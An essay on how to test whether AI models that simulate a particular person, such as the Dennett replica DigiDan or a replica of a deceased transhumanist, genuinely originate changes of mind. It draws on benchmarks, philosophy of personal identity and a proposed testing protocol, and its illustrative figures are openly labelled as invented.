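If a view rests on a reason, removing the reason should weaken the view. In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose RECAP, a set of tests based on this idea. They object that existing tests reward plausible answers without checking how the simulated person reached them.

RECAP, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, would begin with an interview in which a real person explains what they think causes what. Software would turn the explanation into a graph of beliefs, with arrows showing which affect which. In the researchers' example, someone worries less about privacy when they know how surveillance footage is used, and this makes them less opposed to cameras. Setting transparency about the footage to "high" in the graph lowers the probability of privacy concern from 0.7 to 0.3 and the probability of opposing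 surveillance from 0.7 to 0.2. A tester would then check whether the simulated person gives a similar chain of reasons and changes its stance accordingly when one of those reasons changes. The numbers only illustrate the method, and the researchers report no results from testing models.

A paired test changes the situation before the model answers, but this test changes it after the model has adopted a view, perhaps weeks earlier, so the model has to keep track of why it did. Suppose "Ines" has promised her friend the rent money because a refusal would send the friend to the ruinous lender. The tester then tells the model that the lender has gone out of business. If the reason mattered, the model should reconsider lending the money.

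But the model might still support the loan for a good reason, such as the danger that the friend will be evicted. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a method for updating AI agents' memories that allows for this. For each pair of linked beliefs, the software checks whether the first would still hold if the second were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. It labels the dependence "strict" if the first would no longer hold, and "weak" if it would become uncertain or still have enough support from elsewhere. Before discarding a belief, the software also checks that no independent support remains. A tester could similarly have the model list all its reasons for the loan before removing any.

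One objection is that people hold contradictory opinions and may keep a conclusion after losing the argument for it, so a perfectly coherent Ines would be a poor likeness. Li and colleagues reply that they don't require perfect consistency. They want a model to simulate how a person comes to hold contradictory views, and when the person keeps or abandons them. In their view, human contradictions have a history in memory and social life, whereas a language model can contradict itself without any such history.

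The reply is reasonable, but it means that removing a reason has no single correct result. If the living Ines would keep her promise out of stubbornness after the lender closed, an accurate model should keep it too. Testing a model's accuracy therefore requires knowing how the particular person responds to changed conditions.

Several of the same researchers collected such data for *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a test of opinions on healthcare, surveillance and housing. They interviewed participants and asked how their opinions would change under new conditions, such as keeping camera footage for only two days. Language models then predicted the answers from the interviews. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale, or within one on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for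 random guessing. People's own retest score was 85.7%, but it comes from only 13 participants.

HugAgent's models mostly erred by predicting no change when the person did change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, though it was 89% accurate on the direction of change. Pohl and colleagues found the opposite bias, with models changing their answers too often. Their models read arguments and then had to give an updated view, which may have encouraged changes, while HugAgent's models had to work out what an altered policy would mean to someone. Whether a model appears to change too little or too much may therefore depend on the task.

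HugAgent also showed that the models had learned little about how each person changes their mind. GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1% with the person's own interview on the same topic, 44.6% with their interview on another topic, 39.3% with a different person's interview, and 39.8% with only demographic facts. This suggests that twenty years of Ines's emails about money might help a model predict how she would reconsider a loan, but would help much less in predicting how she would reconsider her opposition to surveillance cameras.

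### Changes that nobody could foresee

These comparisons judge a simulated change by the person's earlier views or by the changes other people undergo. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), gives a reason to doubt both standards when the change is large enough. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and alter what they care about most. Paul's main example is having a first child. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire, which everyone who has accepted recommends, although they now judge it with a vampire's tastes.

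Such choices cause trouble for the usual theory of rational decision, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = Σ *P*(outcome) × value of outcome

Suppose Ines is thinking of joining a religious community whose members own everything in common. She may be able to estimate the chances of staying, leaving or falling ill there. But she can't judge how good or bad each outcome would be for her, because she doesn't know what that life is like, and after a few years in it she might no longer care about savings. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

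Critics reply that Ines could learn a great deal from people who have already joined. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats future values like any other uncertainty, so Ines could assign a probability to each set of values she might end up with and average over them. Paul worries that a choice based only on other people's reports would leave out Ines's own point of view. This dispute about rational choice also matters for testing, because even Pettigrew's approach gives Ines a range of possible future values rather than a forecast of the ones she will have.

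If Ines could not have foreseen her later values, a model that departs from the forecast in her emails isn't necessarily wrong. But her lack of foresight isn't evidence for the model, because it is equally consistent with almost any departure, including drift and noise.

It is also unclear whether a person model can have a transformative experience. The model of Ines would read descriptions of communal life or take part in a text-based simulation. If Paul is right that some things can be learned only by living through them, text would not teach the model what communal life is like, and its new values might come from what former members have written. Its priorities could still change, and a tester can study that change without settling whether the model experiences anything.

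For changes this large, the tester can judge how the new values arose rather than what they are. She could run ten copies of the model through a simulated year in the community, different for each copy, and ten more through a year at home. If all the copies that joined end up with the values in a typical convert's memoir, the base model is probably reproducing a familiar story. The evidence of revision would be stronger if one copy came to distrust shared property after a quarrel over a van, another gave up its savings after a neighbour nursed it through an illness, and each change disappeared when the tester reran that year without the event.

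## Who can judge whether an unexpected answer is true to the person?

When a person model gives an answer that nobody could have predicted from the archive, someone has to judge whether the person might have come to it. The obvious judges are experts on the archive, friends and relatives, and the person, if still alive. An experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the experts can go wrong.

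### The experts who preferred the machine

In the early 2020s, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby, Eric Schwitzgebel and David Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 15 of Daniel Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They called the model DigiDan. Dennett, who had agreed to the project, answered ten philosophical questions, and DigiDan answered each one four times. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then saw the five answers to each question and tried to pick out his.

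Schwitzgebel (2025) recounts in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the experts identified Dennett's answer 51% of the time, whereas guessing would have given 20%. But on two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of DigiDan's answers than chose Dennett's. Non-philosophers did no better than chance, according to Karpus and Strasser (2025) in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*.

One of the questions was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. One of DigiDan's four answers was that some robots already do, and it mentioned the ones that Rodney Brooks's group built at MIT. Eleven experts took this for Dennett's answer. Dennett had written that today's machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Only five experts chose Dennett's answer. The other nine picked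 one of DigiDan's three remaining answers.

Schwitzgebel attributes the result to Dennett's history. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for holding that anything has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by ascribing beliefs to it, and he explicitly included chess machines. Late in life he grew much more sceptical about AI, but only a small part of his published work expresses that scepticism. The experts knew his work, and DigiDan's answer fitted most of it better than Dennett's own answer did.

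A split of eleven to five could easily be chance. But experts who averaged 51% overall did no better than random guessing on this question, and that is harder to attribute to chance. Their knowledge of Dennett probably misled them.

Judges who know a person's archive tend to reward a model for repeating the past, and they can mistake a real change of mind for a fault in the model. Suppose Ines, a retired bus driver, wrote 200 emails about lending, refusing in the first 180 and coming round to it in the last 20. A careful reader who weighs them all equally would put the chance of a refusal at 90%. Asked to pick the real Ines's answer from a refusal and an offer, that reader would choose the refusal every time and so reject the view she now holds.

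One remedy is to give recent writing more weight. Schwitzgebel thinks this should be possible, but warns that relying too heavily on a small body of text can make a model's output strange or unstable. Guo and colleagues found some support for favouring recent material in their volunteer's ten years of messages. As they extended the archive backwards from the latest year, the simulated replies grew more like the real ones until the archive covered about eight years, then the resemblance levelled off and slightly declined. But they measured resemblance by overlap in wording, so the result may reflect changing habits of speech more than changing opinions.

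### Fidelity against novelty

Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of Schwitzgebel called e-Schwitz, argues that every such model has to trade fidelity against novelty. A model with perfect fidelity could only quote existing text, while one with too much novelty gives random or generic answers that no longer sound like the thinker's. Sharma compares the choice to setting up software that recommends restaurants. Most people want it to suggest new places that resemble their favourites, rather than list only the places they already go to or choose at random.

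The restaurant comparison suits new topics better than changes of mind. Dennett's late view of robots contradicted his earlier one, and he justified the change by saying that the machines lacked autonomy. This was a bigger step than trying a Thai restaurant might be for someone who likes Indian food. A higher temperature might have made DigiDan deny more often that robots have beliefs, but it would not have given DigiDan a reason for denying it.

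Aaron Zimmerman suggested in reply to Schwitzgebel that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel finds this plausible and connects it to Dennett's own classification of minds, in which a "Popperian" reasoner learns by testing hypotheses and a "Gregorian" one can also build and use tools for thinking. GPT-3 was presumably neither. Schwitzgebel thinks DigiDan might have reached Dennett's later view by itself if it had been a Gregorian reasoner and its conclusions had shaped its later answers.

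Newer language models can reason at length before answering, and software can store their conclusions. Researchers could therefore give a model Dennett's writings up to 1990, let it question itself, and see whether it came to doubt that chess machines have beliefs. But the base model's training text almost certainly includes Dennett's later work and that of his critics. Nobody can repeat the experiment with DigiDan, because its makers deleted it after Dennett's death, as they had promised.

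### Acquaintances recognise a voice

Friends may know about changes that never reached the archive. Guo and colleagues' Individual Turing Test relies on seven judges who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years and were not close relatives. Each judge saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with five simulated ones, and ranked all six by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile of the volunteer did the same. Half of the 60 questions were everyday chat and half asked for opinions.

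The strangers preferred one memory-based simulation's answers to the real ones. The acquaintances ranked the real answers first most often, significantly ahead of the best simulation. The simulations all ran on a small language model, so a current model might do better. The difference between the two groups of judges is still useful, because a stranger can tell whether an answer sounds human but has little basis for deciding whether it sounds like this person.

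Friends notice a narrower range of things than one might hope. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players, a friend and someone pretending to be that friend. To keep players from asking about shared secrets, the researchers gave them an unusual problem to discuss that few people's archives cover, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

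When all the players were human, interrogators identified the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built a model of the lead author from his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography, and had it play against people who had known him for between two and thirteen years. Interrogators picked the model over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the author over the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, these results are all compatible with chance, so they show neither that the model passed as the author nor that friends can reliably recognise one another in a short chat.

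In interviews after the all-human games, players said they had relied mainly on vocabulary, habits such as typos and emojis, and how organised or outgoing someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. Judges who rely on these cues might accept a model of Ines that kept her spelling but dropped her principles. They could also reject a model for using too many emojis, even if it had revised a principle only for reasons she would have accepted.

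Some friends did judge whether a reply was in character. One was suspicious when the model ignored an insult, because the author "would've pushed back". Another was puzzled when the model mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, because he didn't know whether the author had ever been to New York. He could not tell whether the remark came from the base model or from an interest the author had never shared with him. Each friend knows only part of a person's life, so an idea from another part can look as foreign to them as one the model invented.

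### The living person corrects towards a self-image

The person seems a better judge than any friend. Sideloading relies on the person's own judgement throughout. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how someone writes down the most predictive facts about themselves, gives them to a language model as a very long prompt, and keeps correcting its answers. The corrections can be facts or rules such as "be less rude". The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a man who expects to die adjusts a model of himself until he can't tell it from the original, so that it can help bring up his son.

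Turchin and Sitelew propose three measures of a sideload's quality, and estimated them for Turchin's own after about a month of work:

- Facts, the accuracy of its answers about his life: 70%.
- Vibe, how well it captures his style and personality in the eyes of Turchin and his acquaintances: 20%.
- Brilliant insights, its ability to contribute unique and valuable ideas beyond its data while keeping his style: near zero.

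They also list a fourth figure, coarseness, which measures how much of a person's memory the prompt contains. They estimate that a person could write down about 10,000 pages of memories, and that Turchin's sideload contained about 10% of them.

The third measure comes closest to testing whether a simulated person originates something new, and even people who hope sideloading will lead to immortality scored their own model close to zero on it. Their estimate is informal and describes the language models of 2024. The measure is also stricter than necessary, since an idea can be new to the person without being brilliant or unique.

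Correction also introduces a bias. Someone who corrects every answer that doesn't sound right will remove mistakes, but also answers they might have reached later and don't yet recognise as their own. For example, Dennett in 1987 might well have corrected a model of himself that denied beliefs to chess machines. A sideload that agreed with its subject about everything would reflect only the views the subject held at the last correction.

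People are also unsure what they would say. Turchin once asked his sideload what it would tell the readers of an internet forum. It said he had thought about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, which he knew was false. It also made a remark about the weirdness of reality that surprised him. He wasn't sure whether he would have said it, so he had no way to score it.

The judge and the model also don't stay independent for long. Turchin and Sitelew list among the drawbacks that a sideload may influence its subject's behaviour. If Ines talks to her model every evening for a year and comes to share its new view of lending, her approval doesn't show that she would have reached that view without the model. She could reduce this problem by writing down her own answer before seeing the model's.

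### Friends of the dead help to write the character

After a person dies, the judgement falls to people who knew them, some of whom may have helped to build the model. Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist active in the transhumanist movement, died suddenly in September 2022. A developer who had long wanted to recreate someone who had died began building a model of Kiriluk early in 2026, after Kiriluk's closest friend dreamt that one existed. The source material included 2,000 pages of private communications, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories and recordings from Kiriluk's mother.

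Unlike DigiDan, this model keeps a long-term memory of its conversations, and the software restarts it every half hour so it can plan what to do next. It therefore has some of the mechanisms for questioning itself that Zimmerman had in mind. The software places the character in an imaginary garden with a ginger cat, which Kiriluk's mother had asked for.

Kiriluk's closest friend wrote that the model conveys Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately. Others reacted badly, which the developer attributes mostly to their Christianity or their beliefs about consciousness. Neither side was judging whether anything unexpected the model wrote was true to Kiriluk, because the friend was praising its likeness to what was already in the record and the critics were objecting to the project itself. An objection like theirs can hold even if the likeness is excellent. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our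 Relationships with the Dead?* argues that a relationship with a chatbot that compellingly mimics a dead person cannot truly continue the old relationship, though it might support the bond that a mourner still feels.

Grief may make friends generous judges, but a more practical problem is that their own statements shape the answers they judge. After each conversation, the software updates a list of facts about the character, which it reads before the archive so that newer entries override older ones. A description of the system, generated by the coding agent that built it, mentions six trusted people whose statements count for more in these updates. Suppose one of them hears an opinion he doesn't recognise and tells the model that Igor never thought that. The model's later answers will match his memory better, and he will find it more lifelike. The developer also corrects errors by hand every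 day, and so has to decide each time whether an odd answer is an error.

The developer had the mother's permission and assumed what the developer called Kiriluk's "counterfactual permission". This means the developer guessed that Kiriluk would have given permission, since nobody can ask him.

### Hiding the later part of a life

Researchers score a prediction against the correct answer, which they call ground truth. Kiriluk's consent has no ground truth, and neither do most choices that might show a person originating something new. Ines may die before the situation arises. While she is alive, she can say what she thinks she would do, but that is only another prediction. If the situation does arise, she makes one choice in one set of circumstances, and nobody observes what she would have chosen in any other. Forecasts based on similar people are a poor substitute because they favour habit,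 and a great enough upheaval may give Ines values that she could not have foreseen.

A partial remedy is to test the model on later years of the person's life. The tester builds the model from the archive up to some date and hides the rest. The tester then tells the model about later events, such as an illness, a quarrel or a letter, but not how the person reacted, and compares its answers with what the person did. This corrects the bias of judges who know the archive, because a model of Dennett that merely repeated his early views would lose marks wherever he later changed his mind.

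The events the tester passes on should not reveal the person's decisions. A letter thanking Ines for her loan, for example, would show that she decided to make it. The base model's training text may also reveal the rest of a famous person's life, so private people with unpublished archives are better subjects.

A single life also says little. If the model gave Ines a 30% chance of changing her mind about lending and she did change it, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. The tester needs many people. Suppose 30 out of 100 subjects changed their minds in the hidden years. A baseline that gives everyone a 30% chance has an average surprisal of 0.88 bits. Suppose the person models instead give 50 of the subjects a 50% chance, and 25 of them change their minds, and give the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them do. The average surprisal is then

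½ × 1 + ½ × 0.47 ≈ 0.73 bits

The models are better by 0.15 bits per person, because they can partly tell who is going to change.

Even a perfect score would show only that the models can foresee real changes. Suppose the living Ines kept her rule about lending, but her model gave it up for a good reason that she never happened to consider. The test would count this as a mistake because it doesn't match what she did in the hidden years. A model that repeats the past scores well except where the person changed.

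### What data can check and what they cannot

Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, works out in general terms which claims about unobserved choices can ever face a test. The framework simulates each person under two conditions and asks how far data from real people can support the results. Call a person's outcome *Y*(1) if some condition holds and *Y*(0) if it doesn't. The effect of the condition on that person is

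τ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Reality supplies only one of the two outcomes for each person, while the simulation supplies both. Laudy arranges the possible checks in levels:

- Level 0: the simulated outcomes have the same overall distribution as the real ones, separately for each condition.
- Level 1: they also match within groups of similar people.
- Level 2: the simulation predicts each individual's observed outcome.
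- Level 3: the simulated average effect matches the result of a randomised experiment.
- Level 4: the analyst varies the assumptions that data can't check, and sees how much the conclusions change.

Suppose researchers ask a large group of people for a loan. They tell a random half that the borrower will otherwise go to a ruinous lender, and 30% of that half agree to lend, compared with 20% of the rest. Two simulators both reproduce these figures exactly, but they disagree about the individuals:

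| Share of people (invented) | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Would lend either way | 20% | 6% |
| Would lend only if told of the danger | 10% | 24% |
| Would lend only if not told of it | 0% | 14% |
| Would never lend | 70% | 56% |

In B, the story puts some people off, perhaps because they suspect a trick. Of the people who didn't hear the story, 80% refused. The chance that the story would have changed the mind of any one of these refusers is 10/80, or 12.5%, in A and 24/80, or 30%, in B. Each person heard only one version of the request, so the experiment can't show which simulator is right. Asking people again with the story added wouldn't fully settle it, because they would remember their first answer.

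Laudy gives a similar example with a treatment that raises an average score from 5 to 6. In one simulator 87% of people benefit and in the other only 61% do, yet both pass every check up to Level 3. The simulators differ in how each person's outcomes with and without the treatment are related, which Laudy describes with a function called a copula. Data can test the average effect of a reason on many people, but any claim that the reason would have changed a particular person's mind depends partly on an assumption about the copula.

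For average effects, the framework gives a limit on the error. If the simulated and real distributions never differ by more than ε, and the outcomes lie between *a* and *b*, then

error in the average effect ≤ 2ε(*b* − *a*)

For a yes-or-no choice, *b* − *a* is 1. If the simulated share of lenders is within 3 percentage points of the real share in both conditions, the estimated effect of the story is off by at most 6 percentage points.

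This guarantee needs data from both conditions. If the researchers have data from only one, they have to assume that the simulator works about as well in the other, which Laudy calls transportability. This assumption is weakest when the untested condition is unlike anything the simulator has learned from. A tester would usually look for original behaviour in such a condition, so even an excellent record on Ines's familiar choices gives limited support to a claim about what she would do on an island running out of fuel.

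Laudy wrote that no simulator based on a language model had yet passed all the checks for a specific causal question. For now, the framework is useful for making testers state which claims they have measured and which they have assumed. These limits apply only to claims about the real person, since a tester can check claims about the model by rerunning it.

### Whose view is it once the model has changed?

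A model whose memory keeps updating can become less like the person it simulates, and its opinions may eventually seem to belong to a successor instead. Karpus and Strasser examine this problem using Derek Parfit's work on personal identity.

Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He argued that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the copy would have the same memories, beliefs, wishes and character. Karpus and Strasser imagine that the machine makes errors. A small error might change which ice cream the traveller prefers, while a larger one might turn an astrophysicist into someone who thinks the Earth is flat. No single altered brain cell marks the point at which the traveller becomes somebody else. Parfit held that, in the middle of the range, the question of whether this is the same person is "empty",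 meaning that someone who knew all the facts would have no further answer to discover.

Psychological connectedness is what matters on this view. It is the number of direct links, such as a memory, belief or wish that someone continues to have. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit distinguished it from continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections. Suppose the model of Ines keeps 98% of its beliefs, wishes and memories from each month to the next, and never recovers the ones it loses. Each month's version is almost the same as the last, so the chain is unbroken. But after five years only 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, of the original set remains. If the living Ines changes at the same rate and for unrelated reasons, she and her model will share only about 9% of that set.

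By this count, at least, the living Ines at the end of those five years would be no more closely connected to her earlier self than the model is. But Karpus and Strasser think an actual replica will probably be less connected to its subject than the subject is to her own past, and may carry over only "slivers" of her personhood. It is unclear whether a replica without conscious experience can be psychologically connected to anyone. If it can't, they suggest, it could still pass the person's beliefs on to other people, as a book does. They also discuss Patrick Stokes, who thinks the dead might continue in such a replica as persons but not as selves, because only a conscious self can look forward to its own future.

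On this account, the question of whether the new view is hers may have no yes-or-no answer, but a tester can still ask how much of what led to it came from her. If the model of Ines starts lending because it has learned that refusals can ruin the relatives she wanted to protect, the change comes from her decades-long concern for them. If it starts lending because the base model's usual generosity has gradually replaced her caution, much less of the change comes from her, even if both versions make the same loans.

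Karpus and Strasser mention another possible requirement, that a person must be able to form beliefs and desires autonomously. This requirement would be in tension with connectedness. A model that only repeats Ines stays closely connected to her but lacks autonomy, while a model that forms its own views may meet the requirement but become less connected to her with each new view.

Agreement with the person doesn't settle the matter either. Karpus and Strasser suggest that for one human being's belief to live on in another, the second may have to learn it from the first rather than reach a similar belief independently. Suppose the same holds for replicas, and a self-questioning DigiDan, built only from Dennett's writings up to 1990, had concluded that robots have no beliefs because they lack autonomy. It would have agreed with the older Dennett, but because it reached this view from his earlier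 writings, the agreement would not be enough for his later belief to live on in it.

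## How could the tests be combined, and what would still defeat them?

A paired test can show that a choice depends on a reason, but not that a change of mind lasts. Judges can rate whether an answer fits a person without being able to tell where it came from. A tester could learn more by combining parts that researchers have published separately, as the protocol below does. The protocol is not an existing standard, and nobody has shown that it works as a whole.

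### A protocol for one person

Desmond is an invented retired union negotiator whose archive is thirty years of letters, diaries and bargaining notes. He always kept talks secret until both sides had signed, because leaks weakened the union's position. Ruth, a former member, tells the model of Desmond that his secrecy once harmed her. She sold her house because she thought the talks to save her factory had failed, when Desmond had already agreed terms and was waiting for signatures. The tester wants to know whether her story changes the model's view of secrecy.

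1. Fix the archive. The tester makes a dated copy of everything the system stores about Desmond. People who have read it, and who also know Ruth's story, then predict the model's advice in every situation before the model gives it.
2. Run the controls. A version with no persona, versions with the personas of other retired negotiators, and a plain search of the archive all get the same story and the same situations.
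3. Present 40 pairs of situations. In each, somebody asks Desmond whether to reveal a private negotiation. In one version, a person outside the talks is about to do something that can't be undone. In the other, that person can wait.
4. Run each situation 20 times from the same saved state. Then run the second version of each pair another 20 times, to find the noise floor.
5. Return after a month of ordinary conversations, with a new questioner who doesn't mention Ruth.
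6. Try other subjects, such as a family keeping a diagnosis from a brother who is about to emigrate.
7. Have judges rate how well the answers fit Desmond, without knowing which system produced them.

The tester carries out steps 3 and 4 before and after Ruth tells her story. With another copy of the model, Ruth insists that secrecy is wrong but doesn't tell her story.

The first step is harder than it looks because some of a system's memories may be invented. *MemoryForge* (2026) describes software that writes a lifetime of memories from a short description of a character. If a developer fills the gaps in Desmond's diaries this way, the dated copy should include the additions. Otherwise, a replay of an invented memory will look like a new idea.

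The model should also resemble Desmond on ordinary questions before the test begins. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) plots a model's errors against people's own answers, and the slope would help check this. A negative slope means the model pulls extreme answers toward the middle, so it might make Desmond less secretive even without Ruth.

### Working out the scores

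All the results for Desmond are invented. Each stage needs 1,600 answers (40 situations × 2 versions × 20 answers), plus 800 for the noise floor. When the tester compares two batches of 20 answers to the same question, the number that advise disclosure differs by four or fewer in 39 of the 40 situations. The noise floor for a single pair is therefore 4 out of 20, or 20 percentage points. A pair counts as changed if its two versions differ by more than that after the story but did not before it.

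Before Ruth's story, the model advised disclosure in 15% of runs when somebody was about to act and in 10% when they could wait. After it, the figures were 66% and 12%. The story therefore increased the effect of the reason by 49 points, compared with 21 points in the most responsive control, the personas of other negotiators. Thirty pairs changed straight after the story, and 24 of those were still changed a month later.

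| Measure (invented numbers) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the reason | 66 − 12 | 54 points |
| Part added by the story | 54 − (15 − 10) | 49 points |
| Gap from the controls | 49 − 21 | 28 points |
| Share of changes that last | 24 ÷ 30 | 80% |

The difference from the controls is the part of the change that depends on Desmond's archive. The story produces the other 21 points in any retired negotiator this base model plays.

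The forecasters' predictions matter too. They expected disclosure in 30% of the cases where somebody was about to act, but it happened in 66%. If they had predicted 65%, the change would have been a foreseeable reaction from a man like Desmond, and so would not have counted as originating something new, however well it did on the other measures.

The averages are less certain than they would be with 1,600 independent answers, because the answers come from only 40 pairs of situations. If the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 32 points, the standard error of the average is 32/√40, or about 5 points. Running each situation 200 times would reduce this error only slightly, because most of the variation is between pairs. Writing 160 pairs instead of 40 would halve the error.

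The next table compares this model, the candidate originator, with three others that went through the same steps, each with its own controls.

| Invented scores | Replayer | Noise source | Compliant model | Candidate originator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor for one pair | 10 points | 35 points | 35 points | 20 points |
| Discloses when someone is about to act | 4% | 51% | 70% | 66% |
| Discloses when they can wait | 3% | 49% | 62% | 12% |
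| Effect added by the story | 0 points | 3 points | 5 points | 49 points |
| Gap from the controls | 0 points | 2 points | −1 point | 28 points |
| Someone about to act, after insistence alone | 4% | 50% | 68% | 19% |
| Someone about to act, a month after the story | 4% | 50% | 13% | 57% |
| Effect of the reason on other subjects | 0 points | 1 point | 4 points | 38 points |
| Judges' rating of fit, from 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

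Right after the story, the compliant model discloses more often than the candidate, so a tester who asked only about cases where someone was in danger would have ranked it first. The tester can identify it as compliant because it also discloses when there is no need, responds as much to insistence as to the story, and returns to secrecy once Ruth has gone.

The judges prefer the replayer, as expected of people who know the archive. It would help to have someone first rewrite all the answers in the same plain style, so that the judges don't go by Desmond's turns of phrase. The judges could then be asked whether he could have come to this view after hearing Ruth. Machine judges could do a first round cheaply. In *TwinVoice* (2025), a test of digital twins, GPT-5's rankings of free-form answers had an agreement score (kappa) of about 0.65, close to that among human experts.

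In the sixth step, the tester should also include choices that Ruth's story has no bearing on, such as whether to spoil a surprise party, and expect no change in them. A value that spreads to everything may be a fault in the memory. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personality preferences such as impatience or thrift in the memories of AI agents and gave them tasks where the preferences did not apply. The agents' settings for their software tools got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral.

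### The memory is part of what is tested

A frozen language model can't carry Ruth's story into its next conversation. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory for AI agents, explains that separate memory modules emerged because of this limitation. The tester is therefore testing a system made up of the base model, the persona, the stored memories and the software that writes, searches and deletes those memories. Replacing any of these parts means starting the tests again.

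The choice of memory software can greatly affect how often a system acts on what it remembers. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences that users had mentioned or hinted at in earlier conversations. In one session they asked whether the system remembered a preference, such as one arising from a pollen allergy. In a separate session they asked for something the preference ought to affect, such as a plan for a spring picnic, and compared the answer with one from the same model without the memory. No system acted on more than about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% when it had the whole conversation history in its prompt, and on 54.6% when the memory program Mem0 extracted the facts for it.

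Those were users' preferences, and a person model's own values may behave differently, but the paired design is easy to apply to them too. If the model of Desmond has gone back to advising secrecy after a month, the tester can ask in a separate session what it remembers about Ruth. If the model has lost the story, its storage is faulty, but if it can retell the story and still advises secrecy, it may never have revised anything.

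Someone also has to use the system during the month, because otherwise its files stay the same and the delay tests nothing. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) offers a possible schedule. It tests how well models keep track of a user's beliefs, using 2,400 series of conversations with simulated gaps of at least a day. The user's beliefs stay the same, change because of evidence, contradict earlier ones, or come under pressure from the model without any new evidence. A tester could put the model of Desmond through the same four kinds of session and examine its beliefs instead of the user's.

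However, ordinary use alone can change a model's views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political positions after reading long texts. After ten rounds of debate about moral and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated positions (40.0% compared with 24.9%). So the tester needs a second copy of Desmond that lives through the same month without Ruth's story, and should score advice and actions separately from stated beliefs.

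Memory software also shortens what it stores, and repeated summarising can distort it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and estimates it by comparing the current memory with a reliable original record. Suppose the first summary of the conversation with Ruth reads "secrecy can hurt people who must decide before talks end", the next reads "secrecy hurts people", and the one after that reads "Desmond dislikes secrecy". The model might then disclose everything, but its new attitude would have come from the summaries. To check for this, the tester can rerun the later situations with the original transcript in place of the summary.

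### When the designer wrote the change

A lasting change can also come from whoever designed the memory. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a simulated character's experiences produce proposals for revising its beliefs. The system analyses what caused the proposed change, interprets what the event meant and tests behaviour, then accepts, rejects or postpones the proposal. It keeps the evidence and every earlier version. These records would be very useful to a tester, who could see which revisions of Desmond the software rejected. But the designers decided what counts as enough evidence, so the resulting character partly reflects their idea of how people ought to change.

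Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, shows how much an update rule can settle in advance. Each agent has a table of probabilities for moving between moods, such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. After each step the agent reflects on what it did, and software turns the reflection into an edit of the table:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = Normalise(*P*ₜ + ηΔ)

*P* is the table, Δ is the direction of the edit, and η is a small learning rate, which Liu's code sets to 0.05. Suppose all four moods start at 0.25 and a reflection sets Δ to 1 for calm and 0 for the others. The probability of calm rises to (0.25 + 0.05)/1.05, or 0.29, after one such reflection and to 0.72 after twenty.

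Liu's agents started out identical. In a version without a language model, they developed different and stable personalities, while control agents that stored their reflections but could not edit the table did not. The comparison is a good test of whether the edits matter, but weaker evidence that the agents made their own characters, because the controls' tables could not change at all, and a rule that keeps adding to whatever the last reflection favoured easily turns a run of similar reflections into a habit. An agent with only these four moods also can't become anything its designer left off the list.

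The best remedy is to give Ruth's story to several memory designs, including a plain one that only stores transcripts. If a revision appears under only one design, that design probably caused it. The tester could also tell the model a vivid story with a worthless lesson, in which a sale falls through and the teller blames it on holding the talks on a Tuesday. Memory software instructed to draw a principle from every emotional conversation may lead Desmond to adopt that lesson and avoid Tuesdays.

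### Hints, oddity and lucky passes

A language model can often guess from a short written situation which answer its author wants. If a six-line message mentions that a neighbour signs the contract on his house tomorrow, the model can guess that this detail matters. The tester can hide the relevant fact among other vivid details that stay the same in both versions, and add pairs in which the changed fact is urgent but irrelevant. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should write the situations. As a check, the tester can show them to a model with no persona and ask which answer the author wants. If the model guesses right much more often than chance, the situation needs rewriting.

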